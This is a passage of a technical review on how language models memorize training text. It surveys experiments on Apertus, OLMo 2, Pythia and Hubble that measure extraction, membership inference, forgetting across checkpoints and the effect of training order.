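Hernández-Cano and colleagues also examined which kinds of text still scored highly on ROUGE-L, which measures how much two texts share in the same order. ROUGE-L allows for gaps, so it can detect copying even when the model gets some words wrong. Passages with less varied vocabulary tended to score higher. The correlation between variety and score was −0.54 in one stage and −0.45 in the next. Many of these passages were templates, and the team did not regard reproducing them as true memorization of unique content.

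Separate results for two stages provide more detail than the Gemma and Llama audits, none of which gives memorization rates at successive checkpoints. But two-stage results do not track how memorization changes through training, which would require scoring the same texts repeatedly as training went on. The Apertus team released its intermediate checkpoints, training data and code partly so that others could audit every step, as they can with Olmo 3.

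### The case for testing only the released model

A good argument for concentrating on the released model is that outsiders can extract text only from weights they can query or download. If a closed developer deletes its intermediate checkpoints or keeps them secure, text they memorized can reach the public only through later models. Instead of testing those checkpoints, the company might do more good by testing the released weights with longer prompts, repeated sampling or a larger sample.

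Testing at the same point in every release also lets readers follow a company's progress. A developer that changes its data and training schedule each year may not have comparable checkpoints across generations, but every generation has a released model that can be tested. Google's charts show memorization falling across Gemma generations, a trend that unrelated mid-training scores might have obscured. The comparison works only if the company keeps using the same test and publishing the results.

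The argument is stronger in one respect for open weights, because a release is irreversible, as Google noted in its first Gemma report. A company can add a filter to a chatbot after discovering a leak, but it cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. The last check before release is therefore the most valuable.

"The released model" may be many sets of weights. Google published Gemma 3 in four sizes, with pre-trained and instruction-tuned versions, and made compressed copies by training the models further for about 5,000 steps. A company that takes the argument seriously would test the versions people use, including the assistant, and would sample its post-training data, which the published audits don't fully do.

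Such an audit would largely address the fourth claim, that other checkpoints or versions may leak what the tested one does not, provided that the others stay private. This condition fails for Apertus and Olmo 3, whose intermediate checkpoints are public. Old versions can also remain in use after a better one is released. Gemma 3 has a lower memorization rate than the first Gemma models, but people who downloaded those earlier models can still use them.

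The first claim, that one snapshot cannot show how much a model memorized and later forgot, would still be true. A company might reasonably reply that it only needs to know what can leak now. But it would need more than the released weights to find out which stage of training caused a leak, or whether a filter prevented memorization or later training merely reduced it.

The second claim, that the model may have memorized text the test does not elicit, also holds for any audit that relies on a single 50-token prompt.

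The third claim, that text which is safe now may become extractable after further training, is the hardest for this approach to address. About a year after Apertus was first released, its developers continued pre-training from the earlier checkpoints for *Apertus 1.5* (2026). They used about 4 trillion more tokens of text, images and audio for the smaller model and 2 trillion for the larger. The smaller model had originally trained on 15 trillion tokens, so its training data grew by more than a quarter. The 2025 results apply only to the old weights.

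## Documents seen once by OLMo 2

Banaei and colleagues scored the same documents throughout one stage of training, using both a model that trained on them and one that did not. The model was OLMo 2 1B, which has about one billion weights and comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Most of the effect of a single exposure faded as training continued, and the final checkpoint showed almost no sign of it.

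### Repeating a training run with some documents swapped

Ai2 pre-trained OLMo 2 1B on 4 trillion tokens, then mid-trained it on 50 billion more while the learning rate fell linearly to zero. It published the weights from before and after mid-training, the data, and the random seed that fixes the data order. Banaei and colleagues could therefore repeat mid-training from the same weights, with the same text in the same order, except where they substituted their own documents. They had to train only one new model, because Ai2's mid-trained model, trained without the substituted documents, served as the comparison.

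The smallest OLMo 2 model, with 1B parameters, is well suited to tracking memorization through training because its checkpoints lead directly to the weights that people download. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the 1B model came from a single mid-training run, while Ai2 made the larger models by averaging the weights from several runs, each with its own data order.

The researchers assembled 7,814 pairs of documents. The documents in each pair came from the same kind of source, had similar lengths, and were about equally predictable to the model before mid-training. The researchers inserted one document from each pair, chosen by coin flip, and used the other as its matched control. Because the choice was random, a consistent difference between the two groups after training is hard to attribute to the documents themselves. The inserted documents, some of them repeated, made up 0.135%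 of the mid-training tokens.

The main results come from 4,832 pairs in which the inserted document appeared once and neither document was already in Ai2's data. The documents were recent arXiv papers, Wikipedia pages, and posts from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. To check that they were new, the researchers searched about 9 terabytes of Ai2's training data for shared passages of 40 words or more, and replaced 156 candidates. The search could have missed shorter overlaps and loose paraphrases.

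For each document d, they calculated the gain in mean per-token log-likelihood, L, from the twin to the new model:

gain(d) = L_new(d) − L_twin(d).

The effect of training on a document is then the average, over all pairs, of

gain(inserted document) − gain(held-out partner).

*Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) made a similar comparison for individual documents by averaging over models trained on many different subsets of the data. Banaei and colleagues had one model of each kind but thousands of documents, so they could estimate the average effect precisely, but not the effect for any one document.

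### Documents that neither model trained on

Subtracting the partner's gain was necessary because the held-out documents gained too. The new model assigned held-out arXiv papers a log-probability 0.0421 nats per token higher than the twin did, although neither model had trained on them. The gain was 0.0107 for Wikipedia pages and 0.0066 for StackExchange posts.

The shift probably occurred because arXiv papers supplied 90% of the inserted tokens and training on them made other arXiv papers more predictable. Random variation between runs is too small to explain it, since two of Ai2's runs with different seeds differed by only 0.0001 on average on documents that neither had trained on. Differences in hardware and software between the new run and Ai2's could account for some of the shift, but they would not readily explain why arXiv papers moved most.

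For an arXiv paper, this spillover was larger than the effect of training on the paper itself, which was 0.0232. An inserted paper gained about 0.065 in total, and nearly two-thirds of that would have occurred even if the coin had landed the other way. Ignoring the spillover can lead a tester to wrongly identify papers as training data. A comparison of 13 arXiv papers with StackExchange posts, all absent from both runs, made this error more than 99.9% of the time.

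The same error could occur with the plumber's forum post. If a developer trained a model on many other threads from that forum, the model would predict the forum's layout, jargon and signatures better, and the plumber's post would score higher even if the crawler had never collected it. Detecting this would require comparing the post with similar ones from the same forum.

### One exposure

Across the 4,832 pairs, one exposure raised the log-likelihood by 0.0221 nats per token, which makes each token about 2.2% more probable. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs. The effect is real but small. If spread evenly over a ten-token email address, it would raise the address's chance of appearing from one in a million to about one in 800,000.

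That calculation may understate the privacy risk, because a document's average need not apply to every token in it. The digits in an address could gain much more probability than the ordinary words around them, or much less. Banaei and colleagues also measured probabilities without trying to extract any text, so their results are relevant to privacy mainly through membership inference.

At a 1% false-positive rate, the test identified only 3.8% of the inserted documents, even with the twin as a reference, which no real attacker would have. The effect varied too much between documents, with a standard deviation of 0.0309, larger than its mean, so many held-out documents gained more than typical inserted ones.

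Averaging over many documents removes most of this variation. For m pairs, the standard error of the average effect is

0.0309 / √m.

With one pair, this is larger than the effect. With 13 pairs it is 0.0086, and the expected effect is about 2.6 times as large, so a standard test at the 5% level would detect the effect 80% of the time. Comparing the average scores of 20 inserted and 20 held-out documents raised the AUC from 0.767 to 0.990. A forum's owner might therefore be able to show that a developer trained on the forum, even if no single member could show it for their own post.

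The owner would need suitable controls and a good reference model. Another Ai2 run, which used the same data in a different order, was nearly as good a reference as the twin and required 14 pairs. The public checkpoint from before mid-training is much easier to obtain but required 87 pairs.

The detection rate for single documents was low overall but differed widely between sources. The average effect was similar for StackExchange posts (0.0251) and full arXiv papers (0.0232), but the AUC was 0.962 for the posts and 0.718 for the papers, whose scores varied more. With a separate threshold for each source, the test caught 52.0% of the inserted posts and 5.5% of the papers. Among papers of at least 4,096 tokens, scoring the text beyond that point raised the AUC by only 0.003.

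A short forum post is more like a StackExchange post than a physics paper, so the overall rate of 3.8% probably understates how detectable the plumber's post would be to someone with ideal tools. Real tools are worse, and the detection rate with separate thresholds, averaged over sources, fell from 16.5% with the twin to 8.2% with Ai2's other run and 2.8% with the earlier public checkpoint.

### Repeated documents

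The researchers also inserted some arXiv papers between 2 and 32 times. The effect grew roughly in proportion to the number of copies, from 0.0232 nats per token for one copy to 0.0802 for four, 0.3281 for sixteen and 0.7258 for thirty-two. Thirty-two copies make each token about twice as probable as it would be with none. If each of the ten tokens in an email address gained this much, the address would become about 1,400 times as probable, compared with about 1.25 times after a single exposure.

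Detection also improved with repetition. At a 1% false-positive rate, the test caught 6% of papers inserted once, 14% of those inserted twice, 41% of those inserted four times and 79% of those inserted eight times. These rates are rough, because most levels of repetition had only about 100 pairs and one or two held-out papers determined each threshold. Still, they suggest that a document is at considerably greater risk if it comes from a source the developer repeats several times than if the crawler found it once.

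The spacing between copies seems to have mattered little. Four copies within 1% of the training run had an effect of 0.0757, close to the 0.0802 for four copies with any spacing, though the closely spaced group contained only 60 pairs.

### What the final checkpoint concealed

At the final checkpoint, documents that OLMo 2 trained on early in the stage looked almost as memorized as later ones. Gradual forgetting would be expected to produce a larger difference. Over the first 90% of the stage, moving a document 1,000 steps later raised its final effect by only 0.00036 nats per token on average. An auditor with only the final weights could reasonably conclude that the effect of a single exposure persists almost unchanged through tens of billions of tokens of further training.

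The intermediate checkpoints contradict this. Banaei and colleagues scored every document with 24 checkpoints of the new model, spaced about 1,000 steps apart, and the matching checkpoints of its twin. Before a document's insertion, the average effect was within 0.0011 of zero. It jumped after the insertion and then began to fall. Because both models trained on the same data after the insertion, the fall must come from the new model losing the document's effect rather than the twin catching up.

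The size of the jump and the amount of forgetting both depended on when the document appeared:

| Inserted | Measured peak (nats per token) | Share left at the end | Effect at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before step 4,000 | 0.0843 | 21% | 0.0843 × 0.21 ≈ 0.0177 |
| After step 20,000 | 0.0217 | 82% | 0.0217 × 0.82 ≈ 0.0178 |

Early documents at first had an effect almost four times as large as late ones, but they lost about four-fifths of it while late documents kept most of theirs, and the two groups finished almost level. The average final effect for all documents was higher, at 0.0221, so documents inserted between these two periods must have finished somewhat above both groups.

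The final scores still described the finished model accurately. Early and late documents are about equally detectable to someone who can query only the released weights. But the scores are not evidence that the model had forgotten little.

The early documents' effect was nearly five times as large just after insertion as at the end of training. Because OLMo 2's intermediate checkpoints are also available, a test of only the final weights could considerably understate what someone could learn from an earlier checkpoint about whether a document was in the training data.

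The true jump was probably larger than the measured one, because the first checkpoint after an insertion came an average of 495 steps later, after about a billion more tokens of training. Forgetting also seems to have been fastest at the start. Across all insertion times, 68% of the measured peak remained after 1,000–2,000 steps, 39% after 4,000–6,000 and 19% after 12,000–16,000. The surviving shares in the table are therefore upper limits, and more frequent checkpoints would probably show greater forgetting.

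This part of the analysis was exploratory because the researchers had not specified it in their original plan. However, scores were near zero before each insertion, which is good evidence that they measured a response to the documents. A much smaller experiment also found that the effect of one exposure fades. In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) trained GPT-2 models with 124 million weights that were identical until step 200 of 9,536, when different models received different 194-token passages. Fifty steps later, models that had trained on a passage predicted it better than models that had not, by 0.039 nats for one passage and 0.044 for another. By the end of training, neither difference was detectable.

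That result is informative for the 0.039 passage, because the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.025. For the other passage, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of at least 0.079, so it could have missed the original effect even if all of it remained. Neither result shows that the effect disappeared completely. If a fifth of the 0.039 effect had remained, as in the earliest OLMo 2 group, the remainder would have been about 0.008, far too small to detect with eight runs per condition.

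### Why the balance might not hold elsewhere

The most plausible explanation for the OLMo 2 result is the falling learning rate. It was about 92% of its starting value at step 2,000 and about 8% at step 22,000. Documents seen early in training therefore had a larger initial effect, but later batches also overwrote that effect more quickly.

A measure of this overwriting comes from *Octen-WebGR* (2026), which describes a model trained to return web addresses for search queries. It adds up the learning rates, η, of all the steps after an exposure at step t in a run of T steps:

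Λ = ηₜ₊₁ + ηₜ₊₂ + … + η_T.

The report finds that this sum controls how much the model forgets. The model's developers put the highest-traffic queries near the end of their later training rounds, where little training follows.

When the learning rate falls linearly to zero over T steps, the share of the total learning rate still to come after step t is approximately (1 − t/T)². For OLMo 2's mid-training, that share is 84% after step 2,000, 25% at the halfway point and less than 1% after step 22,000. This decline fits the general pattern of forgetting, but not every result. Documents inserted after step 20,000 lost 18% of their measured peak even though less than 3% of the total learning rate remained. Banaei and colleagues also could not separate the effect of the learning rate from that of a document's position in the data mixture.

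Under this explanation, if the learning rate is constant, the jump should be about the same size throughout training, and early documents should finish lower because more training follows them. A large jump and heavy forgetting don't have to cancel. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) supports part of this. It measured forgetting in a constant-rate run at checkpoints between 20 billion and 500 billion tokens, and the curves overlapped completely, so how long the model had already trained made little difference to how quickly it forgot.

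Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Unmasking the Secret Code*. They fine-tuned a language model with 20 billion weights to classify bank customers' questions. They added invented customers with random four-digit codes, each of which appeared eight times in the first, middle or last fifth of training. After training, they ranked all 10,000 possible codes by the probability the model assigned to each.

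With a constant learning rate, the median rank of the correct code was about 780th for early codes, 23rd for middle ones and first for late ones. With a learning rate that declined along a cosine curve, the ranks were about 23rd, 35th and 4,000th, the last only slightly better than chance. Late codes were thus the easiest to recover with the constant rate and the hardest with the declining rate, although the number of exposures was the same.

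The researchers had chosen the settings for both runs to perform well on the banking task, so the runs may have differed in more than the shape of the schedule. They addressed this by testing four models that process both images and text, using the same peak learning rate under both schedules. In every model, later insertion again increased memorization with a constant rate and reduced it with a falling one. These were fine-tuning experiments with repeated codes, so their results can't be used to predict the size of the effect for a document seen once in mid-training. But they make it unlikely that the near-equality in OLMo 2 is a general property of language models.

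Banaei and colleagues warn against extending their result to other schedules, larger models or longer runs. Mid-training accounted for just over 1% of OLMo 2 1B's training tokens, and they did not have the budget to repeat the 4-trillion-token stage that came before it. Their inserted documents also always began at the start of a window, in both training and scoring, which may have made them easier to detect than ordinary training text.

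### After post-training

The researchers then post-trained both models with Ai2's recipe, using identical data, order and seeds. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the average effect from 0.0221 to 0.0155 nats per token. The effect rose again to 0.0199 after preference training and was 0.0196 after reinforcement learning, 89% of its value at the end of mid-training.

The rise after preference training is surprising, because the researchers had excluded pairs whose documents overlapped with the post-training data. The documents did not become easier to detect, however, because the variation between pairs grew more than the average effect did. The AUC fell from 0.731 to 0.708. Over all of post-training, it fell from 0.767 to 0.697.

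Post-training also changed which documents had the largest effects. Across pairs, the correlation between the effects before and after post-training was only 0.32. StackExchange posts lost most of their unusual detectability, with the AUC falling from 0.962 to 0.745, while arXiv papers became slightly easier to detect. An audit of the pre-trained weights would therefore have given a fair estimate of how much of the average effect remained in the assistant, but would have done poorly at identifying the documents most at risk.

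## The order of training data in the Pythia models

By the end of mid-training, OLMo 2 had memorized early and late documents almost equally. Researchers have used Pythia, a family of open models that the non-profit research group EleutherAI released in 2023, to test whether order matters over a whole pre-training run. Order seemed at first to make hardly any difference, but later studies with better methods found an effect so consistent that it can be used to tell which training run a finished model came from.

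*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion weights, each trained once on the Pile and once on a deduplicated copy of it. Within each version of the data, all sizes received the same text in the same order, in 143,000 steps of 1,024 sequences, each 2,048 tokens long. EleutherAI published 154 checkpoints of every model and a tool that reconstructs every batch. Anyone can therefore look up when a model trained on a passage and score the passage with checkpoints from before and after.

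### Counting extractable sequences

The Pythia team expected the models to memorize later data more. They thought a model adds new information to its internal representation and then gradually reworks the whole representation, so it would have less time to integrate recent text. If they were right, a developer could protect sensitive text by placing it earlier in training.

To test this, they ran the greedy extraction test on the opening of every training sequence, with a prefix and a suffix of 32 tokens each. They then divided the training data, in order, into batches of 512 sequences and counted the extractable ones in each. If such sequences are scattered at random with the same density throughout training, the probability of finding k of them in a batch follows a Poisson distribution,

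P(k) = λᵏ e^(−λ) / k!,

where λ is the average number per batch. With an average of five, for example, 0.7% of batches would contain none and 3.2% would contain ten or more. The counts for Pythia 12B fitted a Poisson distribution extremely well, with and without deduplication. The team concluded that order has little influence on memorization, and that placing sensitive text at the beginning or end of training would not protect it.

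That conclusion is stronger than the test can support. The comparison pools the counts from the whole run, so it detects a trend only if the trend noticeably widens the spread of the counts. Suppose the average rose steadily from 4.75 extractable sequences per batch at the start of training to 5.25 at the end. The standard deviation of the pooled counts would rise from 2.236 to 2.241, a change too small to see on a plot. Comparing the first half of training with the second would easily reveal this trend, because with about 286,000 batches, the difference between the halves would be some 30 times its standard error. However, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues got similar results with other batch sizes, which makes a large trend less likely.

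Repetition also makes the comparison less clear. Some extractable sequences occur many times in the data, even after deduplication, so the position of one copy is weak evidence of when the model memorized the text.

### Predicting from a partly trained model

If order makes no difference, a developer can put sensitive text at the start of training and check early whether the model is memorizing it. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, measured how much such a check would reveal. They ran the same 32-token test at seven checkpoints on the first 23 million sequences, about 16% of the total.

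They reported two measures. Precision is the share of sequences extractable at a checkpoint that are also extractable from the final model. Recall is the share of the final model's extractable sequences that the checkpoint already produces. Some of the results for Pythia 12B were:

| Sequences trained on | Share of training | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 million | 16% | 0.918 | 0.500 |
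| 65 million | 45% | 0.913 | 0.641 |
| 105 million | 72% | 0.916 | 0.809 |
| 126 million | 86% | 0.943 | 0.916 |

For every 1,000 of these sequences that the final model produced, the earliest checkpoint had already produced 500 of them. It also produced about 45 others that the final model did not, which an extraction test run only at the end of training would miss.

The other 500 are a bigger problem for the developer because they passed the early test but became extractable later. Later copies of the same text may explain some of them. Whatever the cause, passing the test at 16% of training is weak evidence that a text won't be extractable from the finished model. An earlier draft of the paper reported substantially higher recall because of an error in the analysis code.

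Smaller models were not a good substitute for the 12B model. A fully trained Pythia 1.4B produced only 55% of the sequences extractable from the 12B model, and Pythia 6.9B produced 80%. In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues cite the 2023 study as showing that intermediate checkpoints predict final memorization better than smaller, fully trained models. But in the corrected results, when compute was equal, larger models stopped early predicted better only below about 1% of the full run's compute. Above about 10%, the smallest model that could use that much compute predicted best.

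### Measuring probabilities instead

A sequence can become more probable without becoming extractable, and the tests in both 2023 studies would not detect that change. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, measured log-likelihood instead. Unlike Banaei and colleagues, they had no otherwise identical model trained without the text, so they used passages that no Pythia model had trained on to estimate what the text's log-likelihood would have been without that training.

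Their method, difference-in-differences, comes from econometrics. Let Ȳ_c(g) be the average log-likelihood, at checkpoint c, of texts that the model trained on at step g, and let Ȳ_c(∞) be the average for texts it never trained on. The estimated effect is

τ(g, c) = [Ȳ_c(g) − Ȳ_{g−1}(g)] − [Ȳ_c(∞) − Ȳ_{g−1}(∞)].

Suppose the trained texts score −2.50 nats per token just before step g and −2.40 at a later checkpoint, while the others go from −2.60 to −2.53. The model would probably have improved by 0.07 on the trained texts without training on them, so the estimated effect of that training is 0.10 − 0.07 = 0.03.

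The two groups can differ in how predictable they are, as long as the model would have improved at the same rate on both if it had trained on neither. The method would underestimate memorization if the texts left out of training had near-copies in the training data, as some of the Wikipedia controls for OLMo 2 did.

Lesci and colleagues sampled 14,300 training sequences and 2,000 validation sequences. They focused on the first pass through the deduplicated Pile, which took 95,000 steps, and treated all text from each 1,000-step interval as one group. Each group had only about 100 sampled sequences, and the estimates are again averages.

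In every model, the immediate effect of training on a text was larger early in the run and shrank as the learning rate fell. After the model trained on a text, the effect faded over roughly 25,000 steps and then levelled off. By the end of the first pass, many groups no longer had a statistically detectable effect, and the effect was largest for the most recent groups. Memorization was stronger and lasted longer in larger models, while the 70-million-weight model retained no detectable effect. The pattern over time was similar across most sizes, so a developer could use a small model to anticipate the average pattern in a large one, although small models are a poor guide to which sequences will be extractable.

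These results support the Pythia team's original hypothesis, but they do not hold for every learning-rate schedule. The first pass ended two-thirds of the way through the planned run, when the learning rate was still at least a quarter of its peak. The latest texts therefore had a sizeable effect on the model, and there was almost no time for that effect to fade. This may be why the latest texts showed the most memorization in Pythia but not in OLMo 2, where the learning rate had fallen to zero.

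Lesci and colleagues attribute the disagreement with the 2023 result to different metrics and statistical methods. When they measured how often the model ranked the correct token first, they mostly failed to detect even the immediate effect of training in Pythia 410M, although log-likelihood showed it clearly. If training raises the correct token's probability from 0.30 to 0.31 while another token has 0.40, the ranking stays the same and the score doesn't change. An exact match over 32 tokens is a stricter test because every token must be correct.

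Both findings could therefore be correct, because order may change the average probability of training text while having little effect on how many passages the model reproduces word for word. If so, the timing of the plumber's forum post would matter more for membership inference than for extraction. Biderman, Khan and colleagues now say that later work confirmed the original hypothesis. Their claim is fair for probabilities, but the work they cite relied mainly on likelihoods, so it did not settle whether the number of extractable sequences depends on order.

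### Reading the training order from a finished model

In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) used the effect of training order to test where a model came from. They wanted to let a developer prove that someone else's product was built on the developer's model, even without access to the product's weights. The title refers to a palimpsest, a parchment that someone has scraped and written over, leaving traces of the earlier text.

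The developer takes a random sample of training sequences, looks up the step at which each appeared, and obtains the log-likelihood that the suspect model gives it. The test statistic is the Spearman correlation, which compares the two rankings:

ρ = correlation between rank of log-likelihood and rank of training step.

Subtracting an unrelated reference model's log-likelihood for each text removes much of the variation between easy and difficult texts. If the developer shuffled the training data and the suspect model is unrelated to that training run, its scores can correlate with the order only by chance. The p-value is the probability that an unrelated model would produce a correlation at least as strong as the one observed.

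The correlations were typically tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, but large samples made them detectable. Chance correlations have a standard deviation of about 1/√n for n sequences. With 1,000 sequences, that is 0.032, so a real correlation of 0.02 would be indistinguishable from chance. With 100,000, it is 0.0032, and the same correlation is more than six standard deviations from zero, which would happen by chance less than once in a billion tests.

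Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 models that others had fine-tuned from Pythia and OLMo models. The p-value was at most about 10⁻⁸ for all but six. Among the Pythia derivatives, the three that came closest to escaping detection had become much worse at predicting the original training data, with a loss (negative log-likelihood per token) of 4.5 to 5.6, compared with about 3 for the models they came from. A rise in loss from 3 to 4.5 makes the average token about 4.5 times less probable.

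Further pre-training did not remove the trace of training order either. In Pythia 6.9B, the order of the first 70,000 steps was still detectable after 70,000 more steps (p-value about 10⁻⁶⁶). In an OLMo model with 7 billion weights, the order of the first pass through the data was still detectable after another 544 billion tokens of training, although detecting it took 64 million tokens of queries.

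The test also revealed an apparent labelling error. According to EleutherAI's documentation, pythia-2.8b-deduped was trained on the deduplicated Pile. Its likelihoods did not correlate significantly with the order of that dataset, but they did correlate with the order of the original Pile (p-value about 10⁻⁶⁰). Lesci and colleagues had already excluded the 2.8-billion-weight model because its checkpoints and data order did not seem to match.

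This complicates the claim that one snapshot cannot show a model's history. Someone who knows the training order can recover part of that history from the final weights alone, and the developer of a closed model knows its own order. But the trace appears only across many thousands of sequences. A correlation of 0.1, at the top of the observed range, accounts for only 1% of the variation in rank, so nobody could use it to tell when the model trained on the plumber's post. It also doesn't show how strongly the model had memorized the post at its peak.

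Knowing the order may not always be necessary. *Fresh in memory* (2025) examined a model fine-tuned in six stages, with five passes through the data in each. For each stage's material, the researchers averaged the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. The six averages lay along a straight line in the order of training. A direction calculated from only the last two stages also ordered the earlier stages correctly. The paper suggests that someone able to fine-tune a model might learn something about the order of its pre-training data, though it did not show this for text seen only once.

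### Frequent and rare sequences

The studies of order say little about why a model memorizes one sequence and not another from the same batch. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Florian Eichin and colleagues approached this by splitting each change in a passage's loss into contributions from different parts of the training update. For a passage x and a training sequence z,

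contribution of z to the change in loss on x = −‖Φ(x)‖ × ‖u(z)‖ × cos(Φ(x), u(z)).

Here ‖Φ(x)‖ measures how sensitive the loss on x is to changes in the weights, and ‖u(z)‖ measures how far z moves them. The cosine, or alignment, compares the direction of that movement with the direction that would most improve the prediction of x. Positive alignment lowers the loss on x, zero alignment leaves it roughly unchanged, and negative alignment raises it, which contributes to forgetting. The same formula applies to weight decay, a routine part of training that pulls all weights towards zero.

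The team selected 32 extractable sequences with more than five copies in the data and 32 with five or fewer. They added two control groups of the same size, made up of sequences that had similar numbers of copies but were not extractable. Most of their detailed results are for the Pythia model with one billion weights. The published checkpoints lack some of the information needed to reproduce the original updates, so the team simulated an update at each checkpoint with the chosen sequences added to the batch. The results therefore show the effect that another exposure would have had at that checkpoint.

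The loss on the extractable sequences separated from the loss on the controls within the first 1% of training, at around step 256 for the frequent sequences and around step 1,000 for the rare ones. By step 10,000, the model ranked the correct token first for more than 80% of tokens in the extractable groups, almost double the figure for the controls. Exact-match tests detect this progress later because they require every token to be right. If each of 32 tokens independently has an 80% chance of being right, all of them will be right only 0.08% of the time.

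The early separation of the rare sequences probably has little to do with memorizing them. One pass through the deduplicated data takes about 95,000 steps, so even a sequence with five copies has only about a 5% chance of appearing in the first 1,000. Most of the 32 rare sequences had probably not appeared by then. They may have been easier to predict, perhaps because they resembled other text, and this predictability may also have helped them become extractable later. The controls were matched for number of copies but not for predictability.

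This also affects how to interpret the team's success at early prediction. At step 10,000, about 7% of the way through training, a simple classifier used loss and features from the decomposition to sort the 128 sequences into extractable and non-extractable, and it was correct for 90.6% of them. With loss alone, it correctly sorted 84.4%, or eight fewer sequences. For Pythia 6.9B, the figures were 88.3% and 77.3%, so the decomposition helped more in the larger model.

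These results look far better than the recall of 0.500 in the 2023 study, but half of the test sequences were extractable. In a corpus where only 1% were extractable, the same error rate for extractable and non-extractable sequences would produce about ten false alarms for every correct detection.

The difference between frequent and rare sequences is more informative about forgetting. Frequent extractable sequences had an alignment of 0.3 to 0.4 with the update from their own text, compared with about 0.25 for rare ones and 0.18 for the controls. Each exposure to a frequent sequence therefore pushed the model more directly towards reproducing it. But the rest of the training data pushed the model away from reproducing the frequent sequences, increasingly so as training went on, and weight decay also pushed it away. For the rare sequences and the controls, the alignment with other training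 data stayed near zero.

Eichin and colleagues infer that frequent text needs to be repeated because other updates keep eroding what the model has memorized, while rare text that becomes extractable sits where those updates barely disturb it. If so, a developer cannot assume that a private detail will fade because it appears only a few times. However, the evidence comes from 32 rare sequences chosen because they were extractable at the end of training, so it cannot show how often rare text survives.

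The study also had trouble applying the definition of extractable text. The researchers took their sequences from the list published by Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues, but around 10–20% of them did not prove extractable when tested again. They suspect the cause is small numerical differences between hardware and software setups. A rounding difference can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks. If this happened to one token in 200, about 15% of 32-token sequences would no longer count as extractable.

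Small numerical differences may likewise explain why some sequences could be extracted from a Pythia checkpoint but not from the final model. If two possible next tokens were almost equally probable, such a difference could change which one the model produced, even if the model had not forgotten the text. A developer comparing extraction rates across checkpoints would need to keep the hardware and software the same, and would learn more by also recording the probability of each sequence.

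## Sensitive text placed early or late in pre-training

The Pythia studies used the training data in its existing order. To test whether a developer could protect private text by choosing when a model trains on it, researchers have to insert the same text at different points in otherwise similar runs. *HUBBLE* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) did this with small models. Text inserted only in the first quarter of training left no measurable memorization at the end, while text inserted only in the last quarter was easier to extract than text spread over the whole run.

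### The Hubble models

Hubble is a set of open models from the University of Southern California and the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems. Its eight main models come in pairs. The standard model in each pair was trained on ordinary web text, and the perturbed model was trained on nearly the same text in the same order, with extra passages inserted between documents. There is one pair for each combination of model size (one or eight billion weights) and training length (100 or 500 billion tokens).

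The insertions include passages from books and Wikipedia, chat logs, questions from standard AI tests, and biographies. Some biographies are the opening sentences of European Court of Human Rights cases. The rest describe invented people, with a nationality, birthplace, birthdate, university, occupation, email address and long ID code. The researchers chose birthplaces and universities to suit each nationality, so a model could guess some of these details from others. They generated the birthdates, email addresses and ID codes at random.

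The researchers randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The texts with zero copies are the matched controls. To keep the counts accurate, the researchers removed 7,540 web documents that overlapped with the inserted texts. The copies totaled 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the tokens in the shorter runs and 0.016% in the longer ones.

As in the OLMo 2 1B experiment, the controls also became more probable. Perturbed models gave these unseen biographies a higher probability than standard models did, because the perturbed models had learned the template from the other biographies.

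The number of copies mattered a great deal. The table gives the AUC for telling inserted biographies from unseen ones by their average log-likelihood, in the models trained on 500 billion tokens:

| Copies | 1 billion weights | 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.506 | 0.538 |
| 4 | 0.557 | 0.652 |
| 16 | 0.696 | 0.897 |
| 64 | 0.928 | 1.000 |
| 256 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

With one copy, this test is little better than guessing. A test with a closely matched reference model might still have found an effect from that copy, as it did for OLMo 2 1B. Hubble is therefore much more informative about repeated text than about text that appears once, like the plumber's post.

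### Insertions in one half or one quarter of training

For the timing experiment, the researchers trained six more perturbed models, each with one billion weights, on 100 billion tokens. Two received all the insertions in the first or second half of training, and four received them in a single quarter. In those four, a text inserted 256 times appeared about once every 47 steps during that quarter, compared with once every 188 steps when the copies were spread over all 48,000 steps.

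According to Wei and colleagues' tests, the final model had not memorized text inserted in the first quarter of pre-training. The model with last-quarter insertions had memorized more than the ordinary perturbed model, and more of the text was extractable. However, the last-quarter copies were closer together as well as later, so either change could explain the difference. Comparing the first and last quarters better isolates the effect of timing, since the copies were equally close together in both.

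Wei and colleagues also tested checkpoints every 2,000 steps, using texts with 256 copies. They measured the log-likelihood of Wikipedia passages and, for pairs of sentences with the same meaning, checked whether the model assigned a higher probability to the one that had been in training. They plotted these scores for four of the timing models, all of which had received their last insertion by the three-quarter mark of training. In all four, both scores rose while copies were being inserted, peaked when the insertions stopped, and then fell.

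So the model with first-quarter insertions learned the texts and later lost much of what it had learned. The final weights alone would not show this, but Hubble's earlier checkpoints are public.

The early learning fits with other evidence that models can memorize well early in training. Biderman, Khan and colleagues cite research that found models most "absorbent" about 10–20% of the way through training. Before that, a model may not have learned enough about language to store exact sequences, although it has more unused capacity. The most absorbent period falls inside the first quarter of Hubble's training, so early placement seems to work because of later forgetting. It would probably work less well if training stopped soon afterwards.

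Leybzon and Kervadec's *Learning, Forgetting, Remembering* (2024) provides some evidence against early placement. In this study of the 7-billion-weight OLMo model, memorization rates were high early in training and at the very end, and lowest in the middle. The model retained most of the examples it had memorized early. The paper tentatively recommends putting sensitive data in the middle of training, which conflicts with the advice from Hubble.

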